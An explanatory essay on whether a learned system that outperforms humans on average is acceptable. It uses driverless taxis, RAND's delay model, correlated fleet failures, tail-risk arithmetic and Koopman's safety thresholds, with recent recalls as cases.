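# Whether a Learned System That Beats Humans on Average Must Be Perfect, and How to Compare the Tail Risks of New and Established Technologies

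## Average performance, tail risk and the choice between old and new

A *learned system* is a machine whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A driverless taxi, for example, carries passengers through ordinary traffic using software trained on recorded and simulated driving. On city streets these cars crash less often than human drivers do, but they sometimes make mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as trying to drive past police who are holding back traffic. Some engineers, regulators and philosophers think a lower rate of harm is reason enough to let such a machine do dangerous work, while others think its rare and strange failures should count separately.

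Cities have to make this choice in practice, usually while weighing other interests. In 2026 the Minneapolis City Council passed rules that would have required a human safety monitor inside every driverless taxi. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rules, which he thought amounted to a back-door ban on companies like Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi firm. On October 15 seven council members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Supporters of the rules wanted to protect thousands of rideshare jobs and also cited physical danger. Neighboring St. Paul told its planning commission to study the vehicles and suggest safeguards. Some cities lack the power to decide. San Diego's council voted unanimously in September to ask California for that power, according to Voice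 of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026).

### What the council would want to know

A council that cared only about deaths and injuries, and not about jobs, would probably begin with the crash record. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found a smaller gap, 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

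Such comparisons need a measure of *exposure*, the amount of use over which harm is counted, which is miles here but might be patients for a medical device. Without it, a growing fleet looks more dangerous every year simply because it drives more. They also need a *baseline*, the performance to compare the new system with, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a car with a rate of 3 would be much safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix.

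Waymo's baseline also leaves out freeways, where the cars got into trouble. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit after its cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a widely shared video of one car trying to pass a police traffic break. The department said that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). That finding is consistent with the 82%, which covers only surface streets. A system can be good at the driving it does most and still handle rare situations badly. Waymo meets more of those situations as it expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars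 in 15 US cities that keep encountering situations they have no script for.

Cars in a fleet also differ from human drivers in that they can all go wrong at once if they run the same software. If one person falls asleep at the wheel, the driver in the next lane is no more likely to do so. A *correlated failure* is one in which many units fail together from a single cause, such as a flaw in shared software. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that on the night of March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis belonging to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the streets of Wuhan and left some passengers inside for up to 90 minutes. The article relies on the city's traffic police and gives no cause. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge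 and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July. Stalled taxis are far from a catastrophe, but these incidents show that many cars in a fleet can fail at the same time.

Correlation matters because multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts can greatly understate the chance that they all fail together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the valves fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But a single fire or maintenance mistake can disable all three. If the chance of such a fire is 1 in 10,000, the chance of losing every valve is at least 1 in 10,000, about 100,000 times the figure for independent failures. Using better valves would hardly reduce that risk.

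### The worked example

Analysts usually put ordinary accidents and rare disasters on one scale by computing *expected harm*, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Professional risk analysts often use the word "risk" to mean this sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the usage to a 1975 study of reactor safety, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* gives the comparison of nuclear energy with fossil fuels as a typical application.

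*Tail risk* is the part of a technology's risk that comes from rare, very severe events. In some fields it hardly matters. A year's road deaths come from many crashes that mostly kill one or two people each, so no single crash changes the total much. Other harms are *heavy-tailed*, which means that a few of the largest events account for most of the total. A single earthquake, for example, can kill more people than decades of smaller ones.

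Now take two technologies that do the same job. The established one kills 100 people a year, in separate accidents. The new one kills 20 a year in separate accidents and also carries some probability p, each year, of a single event that kills 5,000. One might picture a faulty software update that reaches every car on the same day. The numbers are invented and easy to work with. The expected deaths per year from the new technology are

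20 + 5,000p

The new technology is safer if p is 1%, which gives 70 deaths, and more dangerous if p is 2%, which gives 120. The two are equally safe when 5,000p = 80, or p = 1.6%.

At this break-even point, the new technology would still look much safer in almost every year, killing 20 people where the old one kills 100. But about once in sixty years it would kill 5,000. Four fifths of its expected harm would come from an event that most of its users would never see. The break-even probability also depends on the size of the disaster. If the disaster killed 50,000 people, a probability of 0.16% would cancel the advantage, while if it killed 500, the probability would have to reach 16%. A council therefore needs to estimate both how bad the worst case is and how likely it is.

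Could it get p from the accident record? Suppose that a regulator has ten years of reports on the new technology, with about 20 deaths in each. If p is 1%, ordinary accidents kill about 20 people a year. If p is 2%, ordinary accidents also kill about 20 people a year. The reports are exactly as probable on one hypothesis as on the other, and evidence that is equally probable on two hypotheses gives no reason to favour either. More reports of the same kind would pin down the 20 more precisely and leave p where it was. Yet p decides which technology is safer. (The absence of a catastrophe in those ten years is a different piece of evidence. It does bear on p, but it would take a very long record to tell 1% from 2%.)

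This depends on the example's assumption that the ordinary accidents and the catastrophe have separate causes. In real systems, small failures may be early signs of large ones. An engineer who found out why a hundred taxis stopped at once in Wuhan might learn a good deal about what else could stop them, or make them do something worse than stop. But the engineer would learn this by tracing what caused the stoppage, not by counting deaths per mile. Waymo's 82% is also based on a count, of injury crashes per mile, so it doesn't provide that knowledge either. It helps estimate the figure that corresponds to the 20 in the example.

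### When nobody knows the probability

So far we have treated p as a known number, but for a new technology it usually isn't known. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to form such a group. (The "risk" in "tail risk" covers both.) This distinction fits old and new technology fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of machine parts. The failure rate of a familiar component is known from long and well-documented use, while a new type of component has only experts' estimates, which need much more revision as experience comes in. The same entry adds that people almost never know a probability for certain outside textbook cases with fair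 dice, so the difference is one of degree.

Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, compares known probabilities to roulette and unknown ones to an expedition into a jungle that may contain unknown dangers. He uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating unknown probabilities as if they were known, as they are in a casino. A committee would commit this fallacy if it could not agree on p, wrote down 1% as a compromise and then announced that the new technology saves 30 lives a year.

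It isn't obvious, though, what the committee should do instead. Refusing the new technology is also a decision, and it means 80 more deaths in every year without a catastrophe. Knight himself thought the distinction makes no difference to conduct when a person faces a single isolated case, because people turn their opinion into odds and act on it as they would on any other odds. Suppose the committee thinks it equally likely that p is 0.1% and that p is 5%. The new technology kills an expected 25 people a year at the low value and 270 at the high value. The average is 147.5, so expected harm favours the old technology, even though the committee sees an even chance that the new one is four times safer. The committee would get the same 147.5 if it knew for certain that p was 2.55%, because expected harm depends only on the average of the possible values and not on how far apart they are. But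 the spread matters for what to do next, because an investigation that settled whether p is 0.1% or 5% could save a great many lives, whereas if p is certainly 2.55% there is nothing left to find out about it.

Some philosophers would not rely on expected harm even if p were known. The prevailing account of rational choice is that one should maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk among four major challenges to this theory. Aversion to risk is especially relevant to large disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies gives 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die gives 0.0005, so anyone who counts deaths equally and adds them up must prefer the second risk. The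 entry reports the criticism that this rules out a common and seemingly reasonable form of caution. In the worked example, a cautious council might keep the old technology even at p = 1%, because it would sooner accept 100 scattered deaths every year than any real chance of 5,000 at once. It would have to judge that this caution justifies 30 extra expected deaths a year.

### Why the standard cannot be perfection

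A council can't avoid these difficulties by admitting only technologies that never kill anyone, because no technology meets that standard. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles amounts to roughly 180 crashes over its whole record. No improvement in the car could have prevented some of these, since the count ignores fault and other drivers will run into the back of even a car that makes no mistakes. Safety equipment also injures people. Before air bags came into wide use around 1990, engineers tested them in many kinds of simulated crash, with dummies representing infants and pregnant women, among others. The air bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly in minor ways, and engineers reduced those injuries by studying real accidents.

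The demand also fails as a moral rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a right not to have others raise your chance of dying, however slightly, would forbid anyone to drive a car in your town and would make human society impossible. A council that enforced this right against human drivers would have to close the roads. If it enforced the right only against the new technology, it would be choosing the technology that kills 100 people a year, whatever the value of p.

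So the council has to accept some risk from whichever technology it picks, and the disagreement is over how much it must know before it picks the new one. One view is that a better average is enough, because once the best estimate of expected harm is lower for the new technology, delaying it leads to more deaths. Another is that a better average is necessary but the council also needs other assurances, for instance about who bears the remaining harm and whether the whole fleet can fail together. The most demanding view is that the council should keep the established technology until someone can put a trustworthy limit on p.

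## The case for deploying a system once it beats the average human

If a council keeps driverless cars out, people go on driving and crashing. Crashes killed 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. In an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon in Pennsylvania who campaigns for driverless cars, compared the daily toll to a plane full of people.

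Those who think a better average is enough start from this toll. The machine would replace actual drivers, who speed, drink and look at their phones, and whose errors kill people now. If the machine's death rate is lower, delay also causes deaths, though nobody can tell which of the year's dead would have survived with a machine driving. Proponents argue that a death from delay is as bad as a death from faulty software, so the machine should be deployed as soon as its rate is lower. In the worked example, each year of delay results in 80 more deaths, leaving the catastrophe aside. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman reports that some proponents call deployment a moral imperative, then disputes the claim.

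Treating all deaths alike is the step most open to moral objection. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes it as purely utilitarian and gives the example of a technology that saves car passengers but kills more cyclists. The claim that human drivers are the alternative is also open to dispute. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) lists cheaper ways to cut deaths, such as speed limiters, traffic cameras and narrower lanes, and points out that Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death and without robotaxis. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply in The Argument, says that taxpayers pay nothing for Waymo, so a city can permit it and build bike lanes as well. That seems right when the question is whether to permit the cars, but it would be a weaker answer if a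 city were deciding how to spend its own road-safety budget.

### Counting the victims of delay

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to estimate the harm caused by waiting for safer automated cars. *The Enemy of Good*, their report, compares allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Nobody was selling such cars, so the results come from a model rather than measurements.

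*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists the inputs a user must supply: how fast driving would grow without automated cars, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated cars arrive and how widely they spread, how much they change the amount people drive, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have. From these inputs, which it doesn't predict, the model calculates the deaths for each year with and without automated cars.

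Kalra and Groves ran about 500 scenarios. The 10% policy saved thousands more lives than waiting did over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). It saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term, when the difference was often more than half a million lives.

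RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, so the cars reach 80% of miles in only 30 years, but they save just 580,000 lives by 2070.

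The authors drew a more cautious conclusion than these numbers might suggest. Kalra said at the time that it was sensible to allow the cars once they were "just moderately safer" than a person. Yet the report also grants that a standard just above the human average may be too permissive, given what society expects of machines, and that a middle ground may save the most lives. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and stated that he had no influence on the work.)

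### A trial stopped early

By 2025 the case could draw on a safety record as well as a model. In a *New York Times* essay, Slotkin compared driverless cars to a treatment in a clinical trial. Researchers stop a trial early if the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo, and Slotkin thought the cars' safety record called for the same kind of response. In May 2026 he and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter, with 18 other clinicians as first signatories, asking governments to clear a path for the cars. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) notes that the letter relies on a study by Waymo's own employees. The signatories want all companies to be required to report their data, partly because only Waymo publishes enough to judge its cars' safety.

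In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier set Slotkin's essay beside a passage by someone who co-wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* and who draws the opposite lesson from medicine. If a drug trial had led to so many deaths, this writer argues, someone would have halted and investigated it. A company testing a cancer drug can't escape the rules by saying that people would die of cancer anyway.

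Schneier found both arguments compelling, but several of his readers answered that patients die in every cancer trial, and that what matters is whether more of them die with the drug than without it. The readers are right, because a count of deaths means nothing until one compares it with the deaths that would have happened otherwise. But their answer doesn't address the rejoinder's better point, which is that the drug company has to run the trial. It normally has to assign patients to the drug or the control group at random and say in advance what will count as success, and in large trials an independent committee usually advises on whether to stop. Waymo's comparison has no random assignment, and the company did the analysis itself. The effect it reports is large enough that it could remain after correcting for a good deal of bias, so these weaknesses are more a reason for outside checking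 than for disbelieving the result.

Stopping a trial early also means testing the drug on fewer patients, which Slotkin's comparison does not account for. There are usually enough patients to show that the drug works, but there may be too few to reveal a rare side effect.

### Does early deployment make the cars better?

RAND's figures depend heavily on the cars improving after they go on sale. A rough calculation can show how heavily, because it is easy to change one assumption at a time. It uses a constant 37,000 deaths a year for human drivers alone, about the US figure for 2016, and straight-line increases in adoption and safety between the points in RAND's two scenarios. The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because the amount of driving doesn't grow, but the ratio between early and late sale is almost the same.

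| Cars go on sale | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 2020, 10% safer, improving to 90% by 2035 | 780,000 |
| 2020, 10% safer, never improving | 90,000 |
| 2025, 37% safer, improving to 90% by 2035 | 660,000 |
| 2035, already 90% safer | 530,000 |
| 2040, already 90% safer | 400,000 |

Selling the cars early saves more lives than waiting because the slow process of replacing the country's cars starts sooner, and the new cars become much safer in the meantime. The initial 10% advantage saves few lives by itself. If the cars stayed only 10% safer, selling them early would save far fewer lives than waiting twenty years for good ones.

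In the 2035 row, the cars improve just as fast without being on sale. Waiting still leads to about 250,000 more deaths, because people start buying the cars fifteen years later. So the argument holds even if use doesn't speed up learning, as long as the cars improve and adoption is slow. If use does speed up learning, waiting leads to even more deaths.

In 2017, Kalra and Groves of RAND thought it implausible that self-driving cars could improve rapidly without wide deployment, because the software learns mainly from miles on varied roads and small test fleets gather miles slowly. Waymo's history suggests they were too pessimistic. By its own figures, the company has passed the 75% mark for injury crashes, with a fleet that numbered only about 3,000 in 2026 and without selling a car to anyone. But its software did learn on public roads with passengers aboard, and nobody knows how far it would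 have got on test tracks and in simulation. The record supports some early deployment, but it is much weaker evidence for putting the cars on general sale.

More use does not always improve the software, either. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might have caused the problem. Koopman told Zipper that companies should restart their mileage count after every major update, since the new version might be worse. Waymo replied that it rigorously tests each major update before release.

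If early miles are valuable because they teach the software, they are also valuable when the car is slightly worse than a human driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that allowing cars not quite as safe as human drivers might save more lives in the end. Counting lives saved over fifty years gives no special reason to set the threshold at the human average. Someone who would refuse to let a worse-than-human car kill extra people this year for the benefit of people in 2060 is relying on some other principle, and needs to explain what it is and why it no longer applies once the car is 1% better than a person.

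Adoption has also been slower than in RAND's early scenario. *Rand's AV Study* (2017), a blog post from the month after the report, called several decades too slow. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox together had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis on US roads in 2026, compared with 285 million registered vehicles. The New Republic cites a forecast by S&P Global Mobility that automated vehicles will make up 0.5% of the US light-vehicle market in 2035. Slow adoption makes the benefit smaller but doesn't reverse it. *AV Safety Research California Traffic Fatality Analysis*, an industry estimate, starts from an 85% reduction in injury crashes and finds that replacing 1.3% of California's vehicles would have saved about 45 lives a year.

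### Would an early disaster set adoption back?

Kalra herself said that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", which might lead to more deaths than anything else. She concluded that the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

RAND's two scenarios give a rough idea of how likely a backlash must be to justify waiting. Suppose that early sale carries some chance of a backlash so severe that the cars never save anyone, and that waiting until 2040 carries none. Early sale saves 1.1 million lives if there is no backlash, against 580,000 for waiting, so it has the higher expected total unless the chance of backlash exceeds 47%. That threshold is high, but it applies to a twenty-year wait, which hardly anyone now proposes. In the table above, a five-year wait reduces the lives saved by only about 15%. A council that thought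 five more years of testing would cut the chance of a ruinous backlash from 20% to 2% should wait.

The best-known setback so far was at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car, which then dragged her 20 feet to the kerb. California regulators fined Cruise for not being fully truthful about the crash, and the crash and heavy losses led GM to close the company in December 2024. The rest of the industry kept going, and Waymo's total rose from 127 million driverless miles in September 2025 to more than 270 million by June 2026. So the public can turn against one company without turning against the technology. But this is one case with one victim, who survived, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to a failure that killed hundreds in a day.

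One way to lower this risk without simply waiting is *staged deployment*, releasing a technology in limited numbers or settings and widening its use as evidence comes in. Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of people bereaved or injured by crashes, wants automated cars to be ten times safer than human drivers before they operate at full commercial scale. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), by a contributor to the proposal, compares it with RAND's result. To reduce the deaths that delay would cause, the organisation would let cars that are two or four times safer run in supervised pilots, where they can save some lives and keep improving. How much this helps depends on the size of the pilots, because most of the lives saved in RAND's scenarios come from replacing ordinary cars in huge numbers, which a pilot doesn't do. In a comment exchange at Changing Lanes, one writer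 objects that even a fully compliant company would spend years on paperwork while people died. Another replies that a measured pace saves more lives in the long run if it avoids a repeat of what happened with Cruise.

### Would extra miles cancel the gain?

The comparison so far has been per mile, but driverless cars may also increase total driving, since riders can work or sleep on the way and the cars drive around empty between trips. In Zipper's example, if the cars are 20% safer per mile and total driving grows by 30%, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

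To see when this happens, let r be the new car's crash rate as a fraction of the human rate. Crashes stay level when each human-driven mile that the cars replace comes with

1/r − 1

extra miles. For a car that is 10% safer, that is 0.11 extra miles. For one that is 20% safer it is 0.25, and for one that is 82% safer, Waymo's figure for injury crashes, it is about 4.6.

Waymo states that its cars prevent more than 80% of injury crashes, so total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, which it considers unrealistic. This understates the company's case because it assumes that people would drive the extra miles at human crash rates. Waymo's cars would drive them at a fifth of that rate, so canceling the benefit would take four extra miles for every mile replaced.

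About 40% of ride-hailing miles are empty, and a Waymo policy manager, writing in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), accepts that this generally holds for driverless fleets. A robotaxi that replaces a trip in someone's own car therefore drives about 1.67 miles for each mile with a passenger. If it is 82% safer per mile, it still causes 70% fewer crashes than the private car. If it is 20% safer, it causes a third more, and at 10% safer, RAND's threshold, it causes 50% more. Replacing a human-driven Uber changes little, since Ubers drive empty too. The extra miles are therefore a strong objection to a robotaxi that barely beats the average driver, but not to one as safe as Waymo reports its own to be.

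The number of empty miles depends on parking. Waymo asked researchers at two University of California campuses to model this, and they found that letting the cars wait at the kerb would cut empty miles by more than 60%. Empty miles would rise where parking is scarce. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo Traffic* (2026) gives an estimate of 62,000 additional vehicle miles a day in New York if the cars could park only 25% of the time, compared with 58% in California, and calls the increase "not massive".

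The case for deployment is weaker for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train or bus. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) puts public transport at 95% safer than cars. On that figure, even Waymo's cars are several times as dangerous as the subway, and each rider who switches adds to the harm. By a crude estimate that mixes different measures of safety and includes empty miles, roughly three quarters of a robotaxi's passenger miles would have to come from public transport before it made the city as a whole less safe. That share seems unlikely in Phoenix but less so in Manhattan. The Argument concedes that the effect on public transport is an important and uncertain question, but insists that it is separate from whether the cars drive safely. A council deciding whether to admit robotaxis has to consider both questions.

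RAND's model includes an input for extra driving. Its scenarios concern cars that people own, which don't need to cruise for passengers, although the owners might accept much longer commutes.

### What the argument assumes about the tail

RAND's model has no input for the chance that many cars fail together. The user enters an average safety rate, and the model multiplies it by the miles driven. In the worked example, this amounts to comparing 100 deaths with 20 and leaving out the 5,000p term.

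A defender can add the term back, and the argument then holds whenever p is below the break-even value of 1.6%. But the defender must estimate p from something other than the crash record, and accept that 5,000 deaths at once are no worse than 5,000 deaths in separate accidents.

A defender of deployment can reply that, for driving, the tail risk would have to be enormous to cancel the gain. At the end of RAND's early scenario, self-driving cars do 80% of the driving and are 90% safer than human drivers, which prevents 72% of road deaths, or nearly 27,000 a year at the 2016 toll. A software failure that killed 100,000 people would have to happen about once every four years to offset that. This reply works because human drivers kill so many people. A much smaller disaster would cancel the gain from replacing a technology that already kills very few.

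The defender can also point out that the worst case grows with the fleet. A bad update to a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis can affect at most 4,000 cars, and regulators can narrow a permit as they learn more, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. This gives a council good reason not to treat a few hundred taxis as if they were all the cars in the country. But the benefits also depend on fleet size. The 1.1 million lives saved in RAND's estimate come almost entirely from the decades when automated cars are everywhere, so anyone who cites that number as a reason to deploy now also has to count the tail risk of a fleet that size.

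## The case that a better average is only one of several conditions

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, agrees that a driverless car should harm no more people than the drivers it replaces. Engineers call this requirement *positive risk balance*. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) gives a stricter version, in which the car must cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. Koopman treats positive risk balance as "table stakes", a minimum that a company must meet before anyone discusses the other requirements.

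Koopman objects to judging safety by a single number. Combining different harms into one score requires deciding how much each counts, such as whether a pedestrian's death counts the same as a passenger's or twice as much, and whether a company that prevents one passenger's death may then run some red lights. Whatever the weights, a large gain for one group can outweigh a loss to another. Koopman prefers what Herbert Simon called *satisficing*, which means setting a threshold for each thing that matters and accepting an option that meets all of them. People need both air and water, and extra air doesn't help someone who has no water. Koopman is not asking for perfection, because once a car meets a threshold, further improvement on that measure is welcome but not a reason to wait.

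### Eight thresholds

Koopman offers eight conditions as examples and states most of them by comparison with people:

1. Positive risk balance: on various measures of harm, the cars do no worse overall than comparable human-driven vehicles.
2. Defensive driving: they avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would, including crashes that somebody else starts.
3. No risk transfer: they don't substantively raise the risk to any identifiable group of road users.
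4. Absence of unreasonable risk: they have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a safety recall.
5. Road rules: they obey them, except where a reasonable driver would have good cause not to.
6. Non-negligence: they do nothing that could cost a human driver a license.
7. Industry standards: they conform to the published standards for safety and security. (Koopman grants that this one is controversial.)
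8. Transport as a whole: they don't make travel more dangerous by adding miles, drawing riders away from public transport or helping to put it out of business.

The conditions overlap, but each catches problems that others miss. A safety recall deals with a specific defect, such as a steering wheel that comes off, so a car that drives worse than others but has no specific defect never triggers one. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Nobody could point to a defect, but the streets would probably be more dangerous than they are now, and only a comparison of crash rates would show it. Defensive driving matters because companies like to leave out crashes that weren't their fault. If another driver runs a red light and the robotaxi had time to stop but didn't, Koopman counts that against the robotaxi.

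Requiring a car to meet eight thresholds also makes it more likely that a good car will be rejected. Suppose a car meets all eight, but each test wrongly fails a good car one time in ten, independently of the others. The car will pass every test only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and each wrong rejection delays a car that would have saved lives. A threshold can also block a large gain because of a small loss. If a car cut road deaths by 30,000 a year and raised cyclist deaths by ten, a literal ban on risk transfer would exclude it. Koopman's word "substantive" could allow the car, but someone would have to judge whether ten deaths are substantive when the gain is 30,000, and that judgment looks a lot like the exchange rate he wanted to avoid.

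### Ten thousand children

Koopman's main argument against judging safety by a single number is a hypothetical in which all cars in the United States become autonomous tomorrow and yearly road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. Every victim is a child in a marked school crossing, hit by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman guesses that headlines about lawbreaking robotaxis killing 10,000 schoolchildren would get far more attention than headlines about 30,000 lives saved, and thinks this would be reasonable.

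All the harm in this case falls on schoolchildren. The country has roughly 50 million of them, so each would face a 1 in 5,000 chance of death every year, or about 1 in 385 over thirteen years of school. In 2022 drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians of all ages, so the risk to children on foot would rise steeply, while everyone else's would fall to zero.

A consequentialist, who judges a policy only by its results, can answer that 30,000 people are alive each year who would otherwise have died. Some of them are also children, who would have died in their parents' cars. Going back to human drivers would mean 40,000 deaths a year instead of 10,000. The driverless world still comes out ahead if we count years of life lost, even though children lose more years than adults do. If each child loses 70 years and the average victim of a human driver loses 40, the driverless world loses 700,000 years of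 life annually and the human one loses 1.6 million. The headlines prove little, because newspapers can show the dead children but not the 30,000 survivors.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would ban the cars, but a council could instead keep them out of school zones. If 5% of today's road deaths happen in those zones, human drivers would still kill 2,000 people a year there. The driverless cars would kill nobody, because their only victims were in school crossings, so total deaths would be 2,000 a year rather than 10,000. A consequentialist would also choose this option, so one can object to letting the cars into school zones without a principle about children or lawbreaking. Much of the horror at Koopman's case may therefore come from the sense that somebody could have prevented the deaths and didn't.

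The two views recommend different choices only if nobody can repair the software or restrict where the cars go. Then the choice is between 10,000 dead children and 40,000 dead people of all ages, and it is much harder to say that the council should pick the 40,000. Koopman doesn't say that it should. He grants in a note that saving lives overall is good, and suggests that acceptance will start with cars that save perhaps slightly fewer lives but meet the other conditions.

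The case gives a good reason to think that a lower total doesn't make a system acceptable as it stands, but it doesn't prove that a council should refuse such a system when the only alternative is worse. It also combines child victims, flagrant lawbreaking and one endlessly repeated mistake, so a reader who finds it intolerable can't easily tell which of these caused that reaction.

### School buses and floodwater

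A *risk hot spot* is Koopman's term for a pattern of incidents that share a feature, such as one kind of victim or one kind of mistake. Companies already use the idea when they advertise that computers don't drive drunk, but their own cars can have hot spots too.

Waymo's cars developed a fault around school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, but the software classified them as blocking it, and they drove on while its stop arm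 was still out. The update had caused the fault, as Missy Cummings had suspected. All 3,067 cars that could run without a driver had it. Waymo replaced the software between November 5 and 17, by which time it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In one Austin incident, a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

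The new software didn't end the violations. NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it has received no school-bus citation since March.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus.

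Those five make the hot spot harder to judge. Koopman is most concerned about patterns that are clearly worse than human driving, and the 19 violations that Austin's schools documented, or the six in Atlanta, can't by themselves show that this is one. That would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how often people drive past them. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall notice doesn't include them. Crash statistics don't help much, because the independent study that found 68% fewer crashes counted only collisions, as Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* points out. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in it.

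On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It had no software repair ready, so it used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

The stopgap failed on May 20, when another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any of the alerts that Waymo watches for. An Atlanta passenger told the local newspaper that her taxi had got stuck in water three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed (AJC (2026)). Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April, when floodwater swept an empty car into a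 creek, as TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports. Here again, nobody has shown that the cars are worse than human drivers, who also drive into floods and sometimes drown. But an engineer can find and correct a rule that makes a car slow down when it ought to stop, and it is hard to justify leaving such a fault in place by pointing to a better average.

Two more recalls followed in November 2026, each apparently covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), one came after eleven incidents in under six weeks in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no repair by the end of the month and kept its cars off freeways instead. The other concerned hand signals from police. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims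 Journal, 2026) traces it to a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions when something blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished that repair on November 6.

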